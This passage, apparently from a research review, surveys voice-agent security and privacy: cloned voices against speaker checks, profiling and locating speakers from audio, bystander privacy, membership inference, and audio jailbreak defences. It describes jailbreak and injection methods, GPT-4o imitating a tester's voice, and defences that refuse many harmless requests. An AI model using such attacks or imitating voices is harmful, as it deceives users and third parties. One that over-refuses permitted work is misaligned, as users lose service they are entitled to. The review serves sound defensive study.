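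This argument is weaker for payments than for conversation. Maria's agent needs to enrol only the people who may spend money, and it can treat everyone else as unknown and refuse their payment requests. Guests could still ask for the weather. Limiting enrolment this way doesn't help when the daughter asks what her mother said about a medical appointment, because the agent must then decide whether an ordinary remark was meant for the daughter.

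*VoxPrivacy* tests such decisions in three stages. In the easiest, a user tells the model a secret and orders it not to tell anyone. In the next, the user asks the model to keep the secret "between us", so it should later reveal it only to the same voice. In the hardest, the user gives no instruction and the model has to recognise that the information is private. The test contains 7,107 items in English and Chinese, mostly in synthetic voices. Models failed in the same ways on a smaller set recorded by 18 volunteers.

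Most of the open models were right only about half the time when the answer depended on who was asking, which is no better than guessing. The strongest commercial models tested, from the Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 generations, also had trouble recognising private information without an instruction. Training Kimi-Audio on about 4,000 hours of such conversations improved its performance. The test measures what information a model discloses, so it doesn't show whether a model that withholds private information would also refuse the babysitter's payment.

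### When the voice is a clone

A better speaker check does not necessarily stop a cloned voice, because a good clone sounds like its target. Training a model to recognise speakers can even conflict with training it to detect synthetic speech. In *Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification*, Savelyeva, Perunova and colleagues (2026) gave models a sample of one person's voice and asked whether a second recording came from the same person, a different person or a speech synthesiser. The recordings came from ASVspoof 5, a standard and difficult collection of genuine and fake speech.

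Without training for the task, Qwen-Audio answered correctly 28% of the time and SALMONN 44%. Basic training raised both to about 86%. The researchers then added a training objective that makes the model represent recordings of the same person more similarly. SALMONN's accuracy at telling speakers apart rose from 81% to 96%, but its accuracy at spotting fakes fell from 96% to 21%. A company that measured only how well the model told speakers apart would have thought it had become more secure.

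A further training objective for fakes repaired most of the damage, and extra training on difficult pairs raised SALMONN's overall accuracy to 89%, compared with 87% for the best combination of specialised systems. However, that combination had a lower equal error rate, at 13% compared with 22% for the final version of SALMONN. Savelyeva and colleagues suggest that the model's probabilities for each answer make poor scores, even when its most likely answer is usually right. Neither result is good enough for a system that moves money without a further check.

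General models do badly even when they only have to detect fake speech. *VeriSpoof* (Xiao and Dang, 2026) tested six of them, including Qwen3-Omni and MiniCPM-o 4.5, on 16 sets of recordings. Their average accuracy, weighting real and fake speech equally, was between 52% and 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Qwen3-Omni reached 90% on one older set but only 51% to 54% on several others. A good result on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of which clones a model will catch.

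Xiao and Dang also trained an audio-language model to examine suspicious recordings. It averaged about 96% on the same task. On 14 public test sets, its better version had an equal error rate of 2.1%, compared with 1.5% for the best commercial detector and 9.5% for the next best open one. Some of that success came from training on data from the same sources as the test sets. On one set, adding such data cut the error rate from 5.0% to 0.1%.

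The trained model can also flag far too much genuine speech as fake when the speech is unfamiliar. In a second set of tests, which used a single threshold for all recordings, it classified 93% of genuine Russian audiobook clips as fake. It needed a different threshold to separate real from fake Russian speech well. If Maria's agent used such a detector with the wrong threshold, it might lock out a Russian-speaking grandmother while working for everyone else.

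New speech synthesisers cause the opposite problem. In *AUDETER* (2025), which tests older detectors on many synthesisers, one detector had an error rate of 10% on speech from YourTTS and 67% on speech from the newer F5-TTS. In *Investigating the Viability of Employing Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), Chuchra, Reddy and colleagues trained SALMONN to classify up to 98% of recordings in one collection correctly, but it did poorly on another.

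Someone could also use a cloned voice to alter part of a genuine recording, such as the amount in a message from Maria. When Xiao and Dang tested recordings with small synthetic edits, a first version of their model caught 78% of them when it answered directly and 99.6% when it first wrote out what it had found in the recording. The training data included edits from the same collection, so the 99.6% figure may not hold for other editing tools.

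Timing makes deepfake detection harder for a live agent. Most detectors are designed for complete recordings, according to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026). A full-duplex agent that starts preparing a payment mid-sentence may have to determine whether the voice is fake from much less audio.

Human listeners are not a reliable backup for detecting fake voices. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 people judged recordings and correctly identified 71% of the fakes and 64% of the real voices. In 2021, a smaller group correctly identified 73% of each. People have apparently become more suspicious of real speech without getting better at spotting fakes. A detector correctly classified 94.5% of the newer recordings.

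### When the model imitates somebody

An audio-language model can also imitate a speaker's voice itself. OpenAI reported in its August 2024 GPT-4o system card that, in rare cases during testing, the model unintentionally answered in a voice like the user's. In one example, it suddenly shouted "No!" and then continued in a voice like the tester's.

End-to-end models can make this mistake because the conversation they continue includes the sound of the user's voice. A cascaded system with a fixed synthetic voice avoids this problem because its synthesiser receives only text.

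OpenAI trained GPT-4o to use a few approved voices, which it created with voice actors. A separate classifier ends the conversation if the output doesn't match the approved voice. In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and about 4% of its alarms in English and 5% in other languages were false. These figures depend on which deviations OpenAI included in the tests. Anyone running an open model on their own computer can also leave such a classifier out.

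The card treats identifying people by voice as a separate risk. OpenAI trained the model to refuse when a user asks who is speaking in a recording, unless the recording gives the answer, and correct refusals rose from 83% to 98%. Maria's agent only needs to check whether a voice matches that of a person who has agreed to enrol. The refusal training doesn't seem to explain GPT-4o's poor results on that task, since a later version gave a usable answer for more than 99.9% of pairs in tests by Thebaud and colleagues.

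OpenAI's later system card for GPT-Live gives no figures for the red teamers' impersonation tests, so outsiders can't tell whether unintended imitation has become rarer since GPT-4o, or how often the newer model would imitate someone if an attacker encouraged it. An agent that started speaking in Maria's voice might in principle give orders to another device in the room.

### Have the remedies been tested together?

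One proposed remedy is to detect device-directed speech, meaning speech intended for the device. According to Wang and colleagues, a model called SELMA does this while also recognising the wake phrase and transcribing the words. They also describe a training method that teaches models to ignore bystanders while still understanding the intended speaker. Either approach could help when Maria is on the phone, but neither would stop the daughter, the babysitter or the clone, because their speech is meant for the agent.

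Another remedy is to mark where each instruction came from. The agent would label Maria's request as hers and the words from the television as background sound, and software would check the label before allowing a payment. The label has to stay attached when the agent transcribes the speech, summarises it, sends it to another model or stores it in memory. Otherwise, the agent could later treat a guest's remark as one of Maria's preferences.

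Most work on such labels concerns text. Wang and colleagues describe one method that separates trusted instructions from other data, and another that stores the origin of each memory outside the summary so that the model can't lose it. For sound, the label is only as reliable as the check that identified the speaker. If the agent mistakes a cloned voice for Maria's, it will attach her name to the attacker's request, and every later step will rely on that label.

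Confirming the request through another channel avoids that dependence. Before sending the money, the bank's app could show the recipient and amount on Maria's phone and ask for her fingerprint. An attacker with a perfect clone of her voice would then need the phone as well. A spoken confirmation is much weaker, since whoever cloned her voice to make the request can also use the clone to say "yes". The message on the phone has to come from the payment software rather than the agent, because the agent may have misheard the amount.

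This protection makes speaking less convenient for Maria, so it is best suited to payments, unlocking doors and other actions that are hard to undo. It also relies on a person who may approve without reading. Xu and colleagues add that, after authorisation, the agent should check what happened, tell the user, and try to repair any mistake. If Maria hears at once that the wrong Marco received the money, she has a better chance of getting it back.

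Some studies have tested parts of this chain together. Savelyeva and colleagues tested both speaker identification and whether the voice was real, and *VoxPrivacy* combined speaker identification with permission to receive information. The Aegis test suite follows voice agents through to their use of tools, but Wang and colleagues class its treatment of the sound itself as partial. They conclude that joint tests of speaker, addressee, authority and final action remain limited, and that the software controlling an agent's actions rarely uses information about who spoke.

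Separate results can't simply be added together to fill this gap. If three checks each wrongly rejected 5% of genuine requests, independently of one another, together they would reject

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%.

Maria might switch some of the checks off. A developer also can't multiply the rates at which each check lets attackers through to estimate how often an attacker would get past all of them, because a cloned voice that passes the speaker check may also pass the detector and address the device by name.

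## What a voice recording gives away

A voice agent has to process features of a speaker's voice to check who is speaking, and those features can reveal much more than identity. Suppose a woman leaves her employer a voice message from a hospital waiting room to say she will be late. The recording also contains her tone, her cough, a loudspeaker announcement, and the man beside her giving a nurse his date of birth, none of which would appear in a transcript of her words.

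Someone could ask an end-to-end model to infer a speaker's age, health or whereabouts from the sound of a voice recording. The model could also disclose what other people in the recording said, even if they never spoke to it. If a developer trains a model on the recording, an outsider might later find out that it was used, or even recover part of it. The evidence for each of these risks differs a great deal.

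### What survives inside the model

Moshi and SALM-Duplex, another full-duplex model, continuously compute internal features as they listen. In *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, Kuzmin, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained a speaker verification system on those features instead of on sound. With Moshi's features, its equal error rate was 6.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

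With SALM-Duplex, the rate fell from 28.5% to 11.2% when the researchers replaced an encoder first trained to recognise words with one that produces audio tokens and was trained to reconstruct speech. The model with tokens kept more of the speaker's identity, although Luo and colleagues warn that rounding sound into tokens may discard acoustic cues. An encoder trained to recognise words can drop some of the voice, which an encoder has to preserve if it must reproduce speech. The two encoders differ in both training and rounding, so the experiment can't separate these effects, but it does show that rounding alone doesn't hide the speaker.

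Exploiting this requires access to the model's internal features, so the risk comes mainly from the company running the model or from anyone who obtains stored copies. The test used people reading aloud, and conversation might give different results. When Kuzmin and colleagues disguised voices before they reached Moshi, the error rate rose to 36.9%, but the model's replies matched the reference answers less well.

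### Guessing personal traits from a voice

An ordinary user can ask the model about the speaker. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could infer eight traits from 22,064 real recordings. The researchers took most clips from public lectures and labelled them using the speakers' biographies, discarding any label that the text only implied. The weight labels and some of the ages came from existing speech collections. The health clips contain coughs, laughter and sighs.

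The researchers told each model to act as a forensic profiler and judge only by the sound of the voice. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers and counted refusals as errors. In the table, chance means guessing evenly among the categories in the researchers' examples, such as three levels of income.

| Trait | Chance | Average of nine open models | Best of all 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 93% | 96% |
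| Accent | 14% | 26% | 54% |
| Age | 25% | 31% | 50% |
| Weight | 25% | 25% | 44% |
| Education | 25% | 15% | 58% |
| Income | 33% | 26% | 61% |
| Social class | 33% | 27% | 47% |
| Health | 50% | 43% | 50% |

On average, the open models scored clearly above chance only on gender and accent, and slightly above it on age. They declined to guess income about a fifth of the time, which explains part of their low score there, but they rarely refused to guess education. The paper's summary says that inference from audio beats random guessing by 46.4%, but that figure appears to describe only the best model's score on gender.

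Random guessing may be too easy a baseline for income and education, where the best scores look more worrying. MERaLiON was right about income 52% of the time, but the researchers found that it gave much the same spread of answers when it received silence. If its answers depend little on the audio, it could hardly reach 52% unless the answer it gave most often was correct for about half the clips. The labels may therefore be less evenly balanced than the researchers say, and always giving the most common label would be a better baseline.

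Wang, Lin and colleagues also report no comparison with a simple classifier. Average pitch alone separates most men's voices from most women's, so older software may be able to match the gender result. They did test the models on transcripts without sound, and the best scores fell below chance. Scores that low suggest that the models refused or gave unusable answers, so the words may still have contained clues.

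The researchers say that step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen3-Omni-Flash's accuracy on accents by 22.1% and lowered Kimi-Audio's accuracy on income by 13.7%. Kimi-Audio scored only 2% on income in the main test, so these figures can't both be percentage points, and the size of the effect is unclear.

Nearly all the models guessed gender when asked, and it was the trait they identified best. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused less than 2% of questions about gender and got 94% right. GPT-4o-Audio was the exception, refusing 63% of those questions and every question about weight. Telling six models not to speculate about personal traits raised their average refusal rate on income from 28% to almost 100%, but the rate on gender stayed below 1%.

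Inaccurate guesses can still do harm if an employer or insurer believes them. In one of the study's examples, a model placed a speaker in a low social class partly because of a noticeable accent, a rule that would be wrong for many people.

### Working out where someone was

Background sounds can reveal a place even when nobody mentions it. *The Sonar Moment* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 16 models could locate 1,444 clips from 72 countries and territories. The clips came from Aporee, a website where people upload recordings with their coordinates. The table gives results for three of the models and for random guessing.

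| Model | Average error with speech | Average error without speech | Correct country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 9,931 km | 9,718 km | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,548 km | 3,727 km | 51% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 2,841 km | 7,069 km | 37% |
| MiMo-Audio (open) | 4,114 km | 6,662 km | 20% |

A few very bad guesses raise these averages. Gemini 3 Pro's median error was 480 km, and it placed 19% of clips within 10 km and 7% within 1 km. It traced one recording to Essaouira, Morocco, from a call to prayer, sea wind, gulls, French speech and motorcycles in narrow streets. Most of the other models relied on the call to prayer and guessed Istanbul or Mumbai.

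The leading models clearly beat random guessing, including on clips without speech. But most of the clips come from Europe, Asia and North America, so always guessing the same point in Europe might also beat random guessing. For clips with speech, a fairer baseline would be to identify the language and guess the country where most of its speakers live. Zhang, Liu and colleagues report neither baseline, nor any results for human listeners.

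They also chose the clips partly by which sounds had helped Gemini 2.5 locate recordings correctly. This makes the test easier than a random sample would be, and may favour Gemini models. The clips are also public, so models may have been trained on some of them, along with their locations.

An employer who already knows which city the woman lives in would learn little from a guess that is off by 480 km, but revealing even the country could endanger somebody in hiding.

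### Other people's conversations

The man in the waiting room is a bystander, someone whose speech the microphone picks up although he isn't using the device. *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (Zhan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces SH-Bench, which tests whether a model can answer questions about the main speaker while keeping a bystander's words private.

For half of the 200 test recordings, pairs of volunteers read invented scripts for settings such as a coffee shop, a gym and a waiting room, and recorded themselves on their own phones or laptops. For the other half, the researchers took two to three minutes of one person's speech from recorded meetings and added 20 to 50 seconds of another person's speech at a random point. They made the added speech 10 dB quieter and simulated a meeting room's echo.

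Each recording has five multiple-choice questions about the main speaker and five about the bystander. Each question has five options, one of which is a version of "I don't know". In general mode, the model should answer everything. In selective mode, it receives a description of the main speaker and an instruction to listen only to that person, so "I don't know" is the right answer to questions about the bystander.

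The table shows how often models chose any other answer when told to ignore the bystander. Some of those answers were wrong, so the column overstates how much the models disclosed. The cascaded system separates the voices, transcribes the main one and gives the transcript to GPT-4o.

| System | Correct about main speaker (selective) | Answered about bystander (selective) | Correct about bystander (general) |
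|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 41% | 66% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 84% | 56% | 43% |
| Cascaded system | 97% | 51% | 51% |
| Kimi-Audio | 96% | 69% | 67% |
| Llama-Omni 2 | 33% | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 96% | 52% | 48% |
| The same, after training | 93% | 6% | 82% |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 94% | 69% | 55% |
| The same, after training | 94% | 4% | 81% |

Llama-Omni 2 seems the most discreet of the untrained models, but it also failed most questions about the person it was supposed to listen to. To penalise this, Zhan and colleagues combine the accuracies for both speakers in both modes into one score, their harmonic mean:

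score = 4 ÷ (1/*a*₁ + 1/*a*₂ + 1/*a*₃ + 1/*a*₄).

One low accuracy pulls the whole score down. Llama-Omni 2 scored 34%, compared with 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best untrained system.

Some untrained models may have answered "I don't know" only because they couldn't make out what the bystander said. When the researchers removed that option, Step-Audio-2-mini answered 68% of the bystander questions correctly in selective mode, compared with 25% for guessing.

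The proposed remedy is to train a model on 3,768 more mixtures made from recorded meetings. Each question appears both with an instruction to answer normally and with an instruction to refuse if it concerns the bystander. The training worked on the real recordings too, and raised the combined score to 90% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 92% for Step-Audio-2-mini. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on the main speaker fell by about three percentage points. When questions had no multiple-choice options, the trained models refused 92% and 96% of those about the bystander and at most 1% of those about the main speaker.

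However, the training also made both models much better at understanding bystanders in general mode. An eavesdropper can leave out the privacy instruction and get a more capable tool than before. The man in the waiting room cannot choose which instruction the model receives. Without the "I don't know" option, the trained Qwen2.5-Omni still answered 55% of the bystander questions correctly in selective mode, so it had learned to withhold much of the information rather than ignore it.

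SH-Bench covers only recordings with one main speaker, and the researchers expect that the trained models may fail when there are several. Disclosure can also happen long after the recording. For example, a shared assistant might tell one user another's secret, a risk that Wang, Liu and colleagues tested in *VoxPrivacy*.

### Finding out whether a model trained on a recording

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular recording was in a model's training data. The answer can be sensitive in itself, for example if the training recordings came from an addiction support group. The same technique could also help a podcaster or musician who suspects that a company trained a model on their work without permission.

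These attacks usually look for signs that the model is unusually confident about a recording. Researchers score them by the probability that they rank a random training recording above a random recording from outside the training set, so guessing scores 50%.

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, attacked two open models whose training data are public. On LibriSpeech, the attack on Audio Flamingo 3 scored 94%, but a simple classifier that measured features such as pitch and loudness, without using the model, scored 99.8%. The training and test recordings differed so much in sound that an attack could succeed without detecting whether the model had memorized any of them.

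The attack did beat the simple classifiers on GigaSpeech, scoring 88% and 91% on the two models, while the best classifier scored 79%. But its scores partly tracked the classifiers', so differences between the recordings may still explain some of its success. On two collections where training and test recordings were well matched, the attack scored between 49% and 52%.

Dong, Lin and Lee conclude that what little the models memorize is the pairing of a voice with its words, because the signal disappeared when they replaced the sound with silence, noise or a synthetic voice. This evidence is weak because the signal was largest on two collections that the simple classifiers could also partly tell apart, and replacing the sound would also remove the differences those classifiers used.

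*AudioTrace* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, November 2026) avoids this problem by assigning recordings at random. The team collected 1,285 recordings from YouTube and fine-tuned three models on 640 of them. Simple classifiers could barely distinguish those 640 from the rest, with 51% to 53% accuracy. The attack has the model write questions about a recording and answer them, then measures the model's confidence in its answers. It scored between 56% and 60% across the three models.

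The score was higher when training had a stronger effect on the model. On SALMONN-2, it rose from 56% to 63% as passes through the training data increased to five, and it reached 67% when the researchers let fine-tuning change more of the model. When they knew the exact questions and answers used in training, they scored about 82% on two models, but a podcaster would rarely have that information. Some of that success came from remembered text, since the score was still about 58% when noise as loud as the recording covered the speech.

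The results are too weak to prove that a company used somebody's recording. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of unused recordings, the attack correctly flagged only 6% to 10% of those used in training. If one recording in 100 was in the training data, only about one in 50 flagged recordings would have been used, even at the 10% rate. Sun and colleagues describe the scores as statistical evidence rather than definitive proof.

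### Getting a recording back out

None of these attacks recovers a recording. Extraction, which makes a model reproduce its training data, is well established for text. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) found that, in one test, the largest version of GPT-2 memorised more than 18 times as much content as the smallest.

There is much less evidence for speech. *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It* (2023) found no earlier work that had reconstructed the audio used to train a speech recogniser. Existing attacks could extract only words from common, structured parts of the training data. The paper also notes that attacks on language models, which generate each token from those before it, don't apply directly to recognisers that don't generate text this way.

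Audio-language models generate answers one token at a time, so attacks developed for text might recover transcripts of private conversations. A model that replies only in text can't reproduce the sound of a recording, but one that generates audio tokens, such as Moshi, might in principle continue a familiar recording in the original voice.

Showing that this had happened would take careful controls. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that an output counts as extraction only if the model's probability of producing it was high enough to indicate memorisation, and that a prompt containing the answer can create a false success. A matching voice would be weak evidence, because GPT-4o sometimes copied the voice of a tester it had just heard. Researchers would also need to play the model the openings of both training recordings and similar recordings it had never trained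 on, and show that it continued the training recordings much more accurately.

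## What defences cover and what they cost

Training a model to withhold what bystanders said protects one kind of information, but developers would prefer a defence that works against many attacks. Researchers have tried altering the audio before the model processes it, screening requests with a separate filter, adjusting the model's internal activity as it answers, and training it further on spoken requests. Nearly all of this work addresses jailbreaks.

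### Changing the sound

A developer can try to disrupt an adversarial perturbation by adding random noise to every recording, smoothing the waveform, or lowering and then restoring the sample rate. *ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested all three on four open models. Without a defence, AdvWave, Kang and colleagues' attack that adds a computed sound after the request, succeeded 53.5% of the time on average. Noise lowered that to 15%, smoothing to 18% and resampling to 21.5%. None of the three helped against requests reworded to be persuasive, because that attack depends on the words, which the processing leaves intact. Those requests succeeded 41% of the time without a defence and 43% with each of the three.

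Noise also interferes with ordinary use. In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2-Audio got 2.6% of words wrong when transcribing clear speech, and between 7% and 28% when they added white noise, depending on its strength. On harder recordings, the strongest noise raised the error rate from 5% to 58%.

Jin and colleagues' own defence uses the attacker's method in reverse. They compute one universal change that makes a model refuse jailbreaks, and add it to every input. The change applies to the spectrogram, a grid that gives the energy in each of 128 frequency bands at each moment. For each band, the researchers calculate

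*s* = *r* ÷ *w*,

where *r* is how strongly a small change in that band affects the model's tendency to refuse, and *w* is how strongly it affects transcription. They keep the 48 bands with the highest scores and look for the change *d* that solves

minimise the average of *L*(*M*(*S*(*x*) + *m* · *d*), *t*), subject to |*d*| ≤ ε.

Here *S*(*x*) is the spectrogram of a jailbreak recording, *t* is a standard refusal, and *m* is 1 in the chosen bands and 0 elsewhere. The researchers used 50 harmful requests, each altered by three attacks.

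The defence lowered the average success rate of six attacks, including three that were not used to build it, from 41.6% to 14.6%. AdvWave's success rate fell to 4.6%, but that of persuasive rewording fell only to 36%. On Qwen2-Audio, the defence raised the word error rate from 6.9% to 8.7%, and changing every band would have raised it to 26.9%. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the defence had to change every band, and average answer quality dropped from 7.3 to 6.0 out of ten. Jin and colleagues do not report how often the defended models refuse benign requests, although a sound designed to trigger refusals could easily trigger too many.

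On Llama-Omni, the defence cut AdvWave's success rate from 78% to 3%. When the attacker adapted by adding the protective sound while computing the attack, the success rate was only 11.9% below its original level, so the attack still worked about two times in three. Every other defence in the test let through more than 70% of adaptive attacks, and the attack got stronger when the attacker accounted for smoothing. An adaptive attacker needs the model's weights and the protective sound, which a company can keep secret but the publisher of an open model can't.

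### Filters and what a transcript leaves out

A filter checks each request before the model answers. VoiceShield, for example, is a classifier built on OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper. It takes about 0.14 seconds to classify a recording as malicious or not. If it flags the recording, the user gets a fixed refusal and the audio-language model never runs.

Simpler filters check only a transcript, which can get the harmful words wrong. Djanibekov and colleagues ran their jailbreak recordings through Whisper and found that it misheard 6% to 17% of the words, depending on the topic. It made the most errors on sensitive words, and in one transcript "bomb" became "van". The researchers had not tried to fool Whisper, but both of the models they attacked use its encoder, which may be why their changes to the audio affected it too. WhisperInject works even when the transcript is correct, because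 the speech contains no harmful words. A filter that checks only words also can't tell that a question about a power drill came from a child.

Many tests would not expose these gaps. *AudioGuard* (2026) argues that reading written harmful prompts aloud in a synthetic voice tests little more than transcript moderation. Developers can instead use an audio-language model as the filter, so that it can take the sound into account. According to *AudioGuard*, this can be expensive, the results depend on the wording of the instructions, and such models often apply definitions of harm written for text.

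### Would a cascaded system be safer?

In a cascaded system, the filter and the language model receive the same transcript. A perturbation can affect the answer only by changing that transcript, which the filter can check. In an end-to-end model, the filter's transcript may differ from what the model extracts from the sound, and an attacker can exploit that difference. The shared transcript is a better argument for cascades than human readability, since most transcripts go unread.

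The protection depends on the attacker's words looking suspicious. An ultrasonic command to text someone the user's location and an instruction in a podcast to forward emails are both transcribed as ordinary sentences. Transcription might make injected instructions more effective, since the models that Zhang, Baroian and colleagues tested followed hidden tool requests far more often in text than in speech. The recogniser can also contain a backdoor. Wang and colleagues conclude in their survey that protecting one stage of a voice agent does not necessarily protect the whole system.

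A cascade makes sense for a service that books appointments, where the words usually contain everything the system needs and software can confirm each change. It is a poor choice for a homework helper that has to recognise when a child is speaking. A developer could add a separate model to estimate the speaker's age and pass on the result as text, but that model would need its own protection.

### Steering the model while it answers

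A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A developer with access to the activations can change them while the model runs, without retraining it.

In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) first tried a method that works on text models. They subtracted the average activations for harmful requests from those for harmless ones, and added the difference to the model's activations to push it towards safe behaviour. With spoken requests, this instead raised Qwen2-Audio's rate of harmful answers on a set of harmful questions from 52% to 84%. They suggest that the activations for harmful and harmless speech are too far apart for the difference between them to be a useful direction.

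Their solution takes the direction from text. They run 100 harmful spoken questions through the model twice, once as they are and once with a typed refusal, such as "I cannot assist with that", after the instruction. The average difference in activations, *v*, points towards refusing. Adding *v* alone would also make the model refuse harmless questions, so they record the activations for 100 harmless questions and find the ten main directions, *U*, in which these vary. They remove those directions from *v* and add a small multiple of the rest to the activations, *h*, as the model writes its answer:

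*v*′ = *v* − *UU*ᵀ*v*, then *h*′ = *h* + 0.1*v*′.

This lowered Qwen2-Audio's rate of harmful answers on the same questions from 52% to 11%. The table shows results for three newer models and for AdaShield, a written instruction to check the audio for harmful content before answering. The harmless questions resembled the harmful ones. For example, one was about how to get an official bank statement, and its harmful counterpart was about how to make a fake one.

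| Model | Defence | Harmful answers | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | None | 42.0% | 0.0% |
| | AdaShield | 25.2% | 54.4% |
| | SARSteer | 31.2% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | None | 7.2% | 1.0% |
| | AdaShield | 3.6% | 55.2% |
| | SARSteer | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | None | 34.0% | 0.4% |
| | AdaShield | 2.4% | 54.0% |
| | SARSteer | 30.0% | 0.8% |

SARSteer adds almost no refusals of harmless questions, but it does little to reduce Voxtral-Mini's harmful answers. AdaShield nearly eliminates them, but it also makes the model refuse more than half of the harmless questions.

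Lin and colleagues call some of their further tests adaptive, but they don't say that they redesigned any attack to overcome the steering. In one of these tests, another language model reworded the requests, and SARSteer lowered the success rate on Kimi-Audio from 58% to 10% in 50 attempts. In another, they perturbed the waveform. That attack succeeded 24% of the time on undefended Qwen2-Audio, less than half as often as the plain spoken questions, so resisting it is weak evidence of robustness.

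### Patching disturbed neurons

In SPIRIT, Djanibekov and colleagues compare each neuron's activity on a clean recording with its activity on the same recording with an adversarial perturbation. They then replace the activity of the neurons that differ most with the values from the clean recording. On Qwen2-Audio, patching 5% of the neurons they examined in the language model in this way stopped 96% of the jailbreaks, and patching 20% stopped 99%. The quality of answers to ordinary questions stayed at about 6.8 out of ten.

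A real system wouldn't have the clean recording. Djanibekov and colleagues propose substituting a version of the input cleaned by noise-removal software, and they did this when they measured the quality of ordinary answers. But they used the clean originals when they measured how many attacks the defence stopped, so no single experiment shows how the complete defence performs. Noise removal by itself stopped 99% of the attacks and lowered the quality score to 6.3. Adding patching therefore gives better answers rather than better security, and it requires running the model three times. The researchers also didn't recompute the perturbations to overcome the patch.

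*AEGIS* (September 2026) intervenes only when a request seems risky. It reports that a successful jailbreak can leave signs of risk in a model's middle layers even though the model doesn't refuse. The defence measures those signs and, when they are strong enough, switches on small additional components in later layers that make refusal more likely. *AEGIS* was tested on six models and three sets of jailbreaks, and reportedly also works on kinds of jailbreak left out of its training. A natural adaptive test would be to give an attacker the weights, since they could try to suppress the signs of risk as well as the refusal.

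### Training on spoken requests

In adversarial training, a developer computes attacks against the model, trains it to refuse them, and repeats the process as the model changes. The aim is to find weights that

minimise the average over *x* of max *L*(*M*(*x* + *d*), *t*), with the maximum taken over |*d*| ≤ ε,

where *t* is now a refusal. The inner maximum is the most effective attack within the limit, and the training teaches the model to refuse even then. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* describes work by Alexos and colleagues that did this with synthetic harmful speech and made a speech model safer than standard safety training had. Computing new attacks throughout training is expensive, and the model may learn to resist only the kinds of attack it trained on.

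In *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained models to represent harmful and harmless requests differently. Their method raised refusals of harmless requests by only 0.88% on average. They designed it for plain harmful questions and acknowledge that jailbreaks and adversarial audio may still get past it.

The method also seems to need a lot of data. When Lin and colleagues reproduced it on Qwen2-Audio with 100 examples, compared with more than 2,000 in the original, it didn't reduce harmful answers. On one test set, the share of harmful answers rose from 27.5% to 38.4%. This was a fair test of what a developer with little data could expect, but not of how well the method works with as much data as the original used.

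### Ten models, five attacks and two defences

These studies used different models, requests and scoring, so their figures can't be used to rank the defences. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (May 2026) compared VoiceShield, under the same test conditions, with a written instruction to answer harmless requests normally and refuse harmful ones. The test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, a standard collection, turned into synthetic speech and played to ten open models.

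Three of the attacks reworded the request: one as a familiar text jailbreak, another as a role-play, and the third as one item among several harmless ones. The other two used 20 versions of each recording and succeeded if any version worked. One varied the speaker's voice and language, and the other edited the sound, for instance by changing its pitch or adding echo. The table gives averages across the ten models.

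| Attack | No defence | VoiceShield | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Text jailbreak read aloud | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Role-play | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Hidden among harmless requests | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Best of 20 voices and languages | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Best of 20 sound edits | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| **Average** | **24.5%** | **16.5%** | **6.4%** |
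| **Harmless requests refused** | **17.1%** | **30.7%** | **46.1%** |

The averages include the plain requests, which makes all three columns look safer. Without that row, the averages are 28% with no defence, 19% with VoiceShield and 8% with the instruction.

VoiceShield stopped nearly every undisguised jailbreak but had almost no effect when the attacker could try 20 voices. The researchers attribute this to the range of voices, but the attack also translated many requests from English into one of nine other languages. VoiceShield may therefore have failed partly because it handles those languages poorly. Translation could also explain why this attack worked twice as often as editing the sound. Repetition alone can't explain its success, because the researchers set the models to choose the most likely word every time, so an identical recording should get an identical answer.

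Trying 20 voices took about 75 seconds per request, including speech synthesis, compared with 12 seconds for a role-play. A determined user can easily spare the extra minute, but a company would notice 20 similar requests in a row more easily than one role-play.

The models differed greatly even without a defence. MOSS-Audio-4B had the lowest average attack success rate, 5%, but refused 56% of harmless requests. Voxtral-Small had the highest, 54%, and refused only 1% of harmless requests. The instruction's effects also varied by model. On Audio Flamingo 3, it cut the average attack success rate from 26% to 1% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 6% to 53%. On MiDashengLM, it cut the success rate from 32% to 11% and raised refusals only from 5% to 14%. On Voxtral-Small, requests hidden among harmless ones succeeded more often with the instruction (50%) than without it (39%). Developers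 therefore have to test an instruction on the model they will use it with.

### What the refusals mean for users

Out of 1,000 harmless requests like those in the test, the undefended models would refuse about 171. VoiceShield would raise that to 307, and the instruction would raise it to 461, or 290 more than with no defence. Based on the averages in the table, the instruction would prevent about 181 harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests. Most services receive many more harmless requests than harmful ones, so the extra refusals would far outnumber the attacks it stopped.

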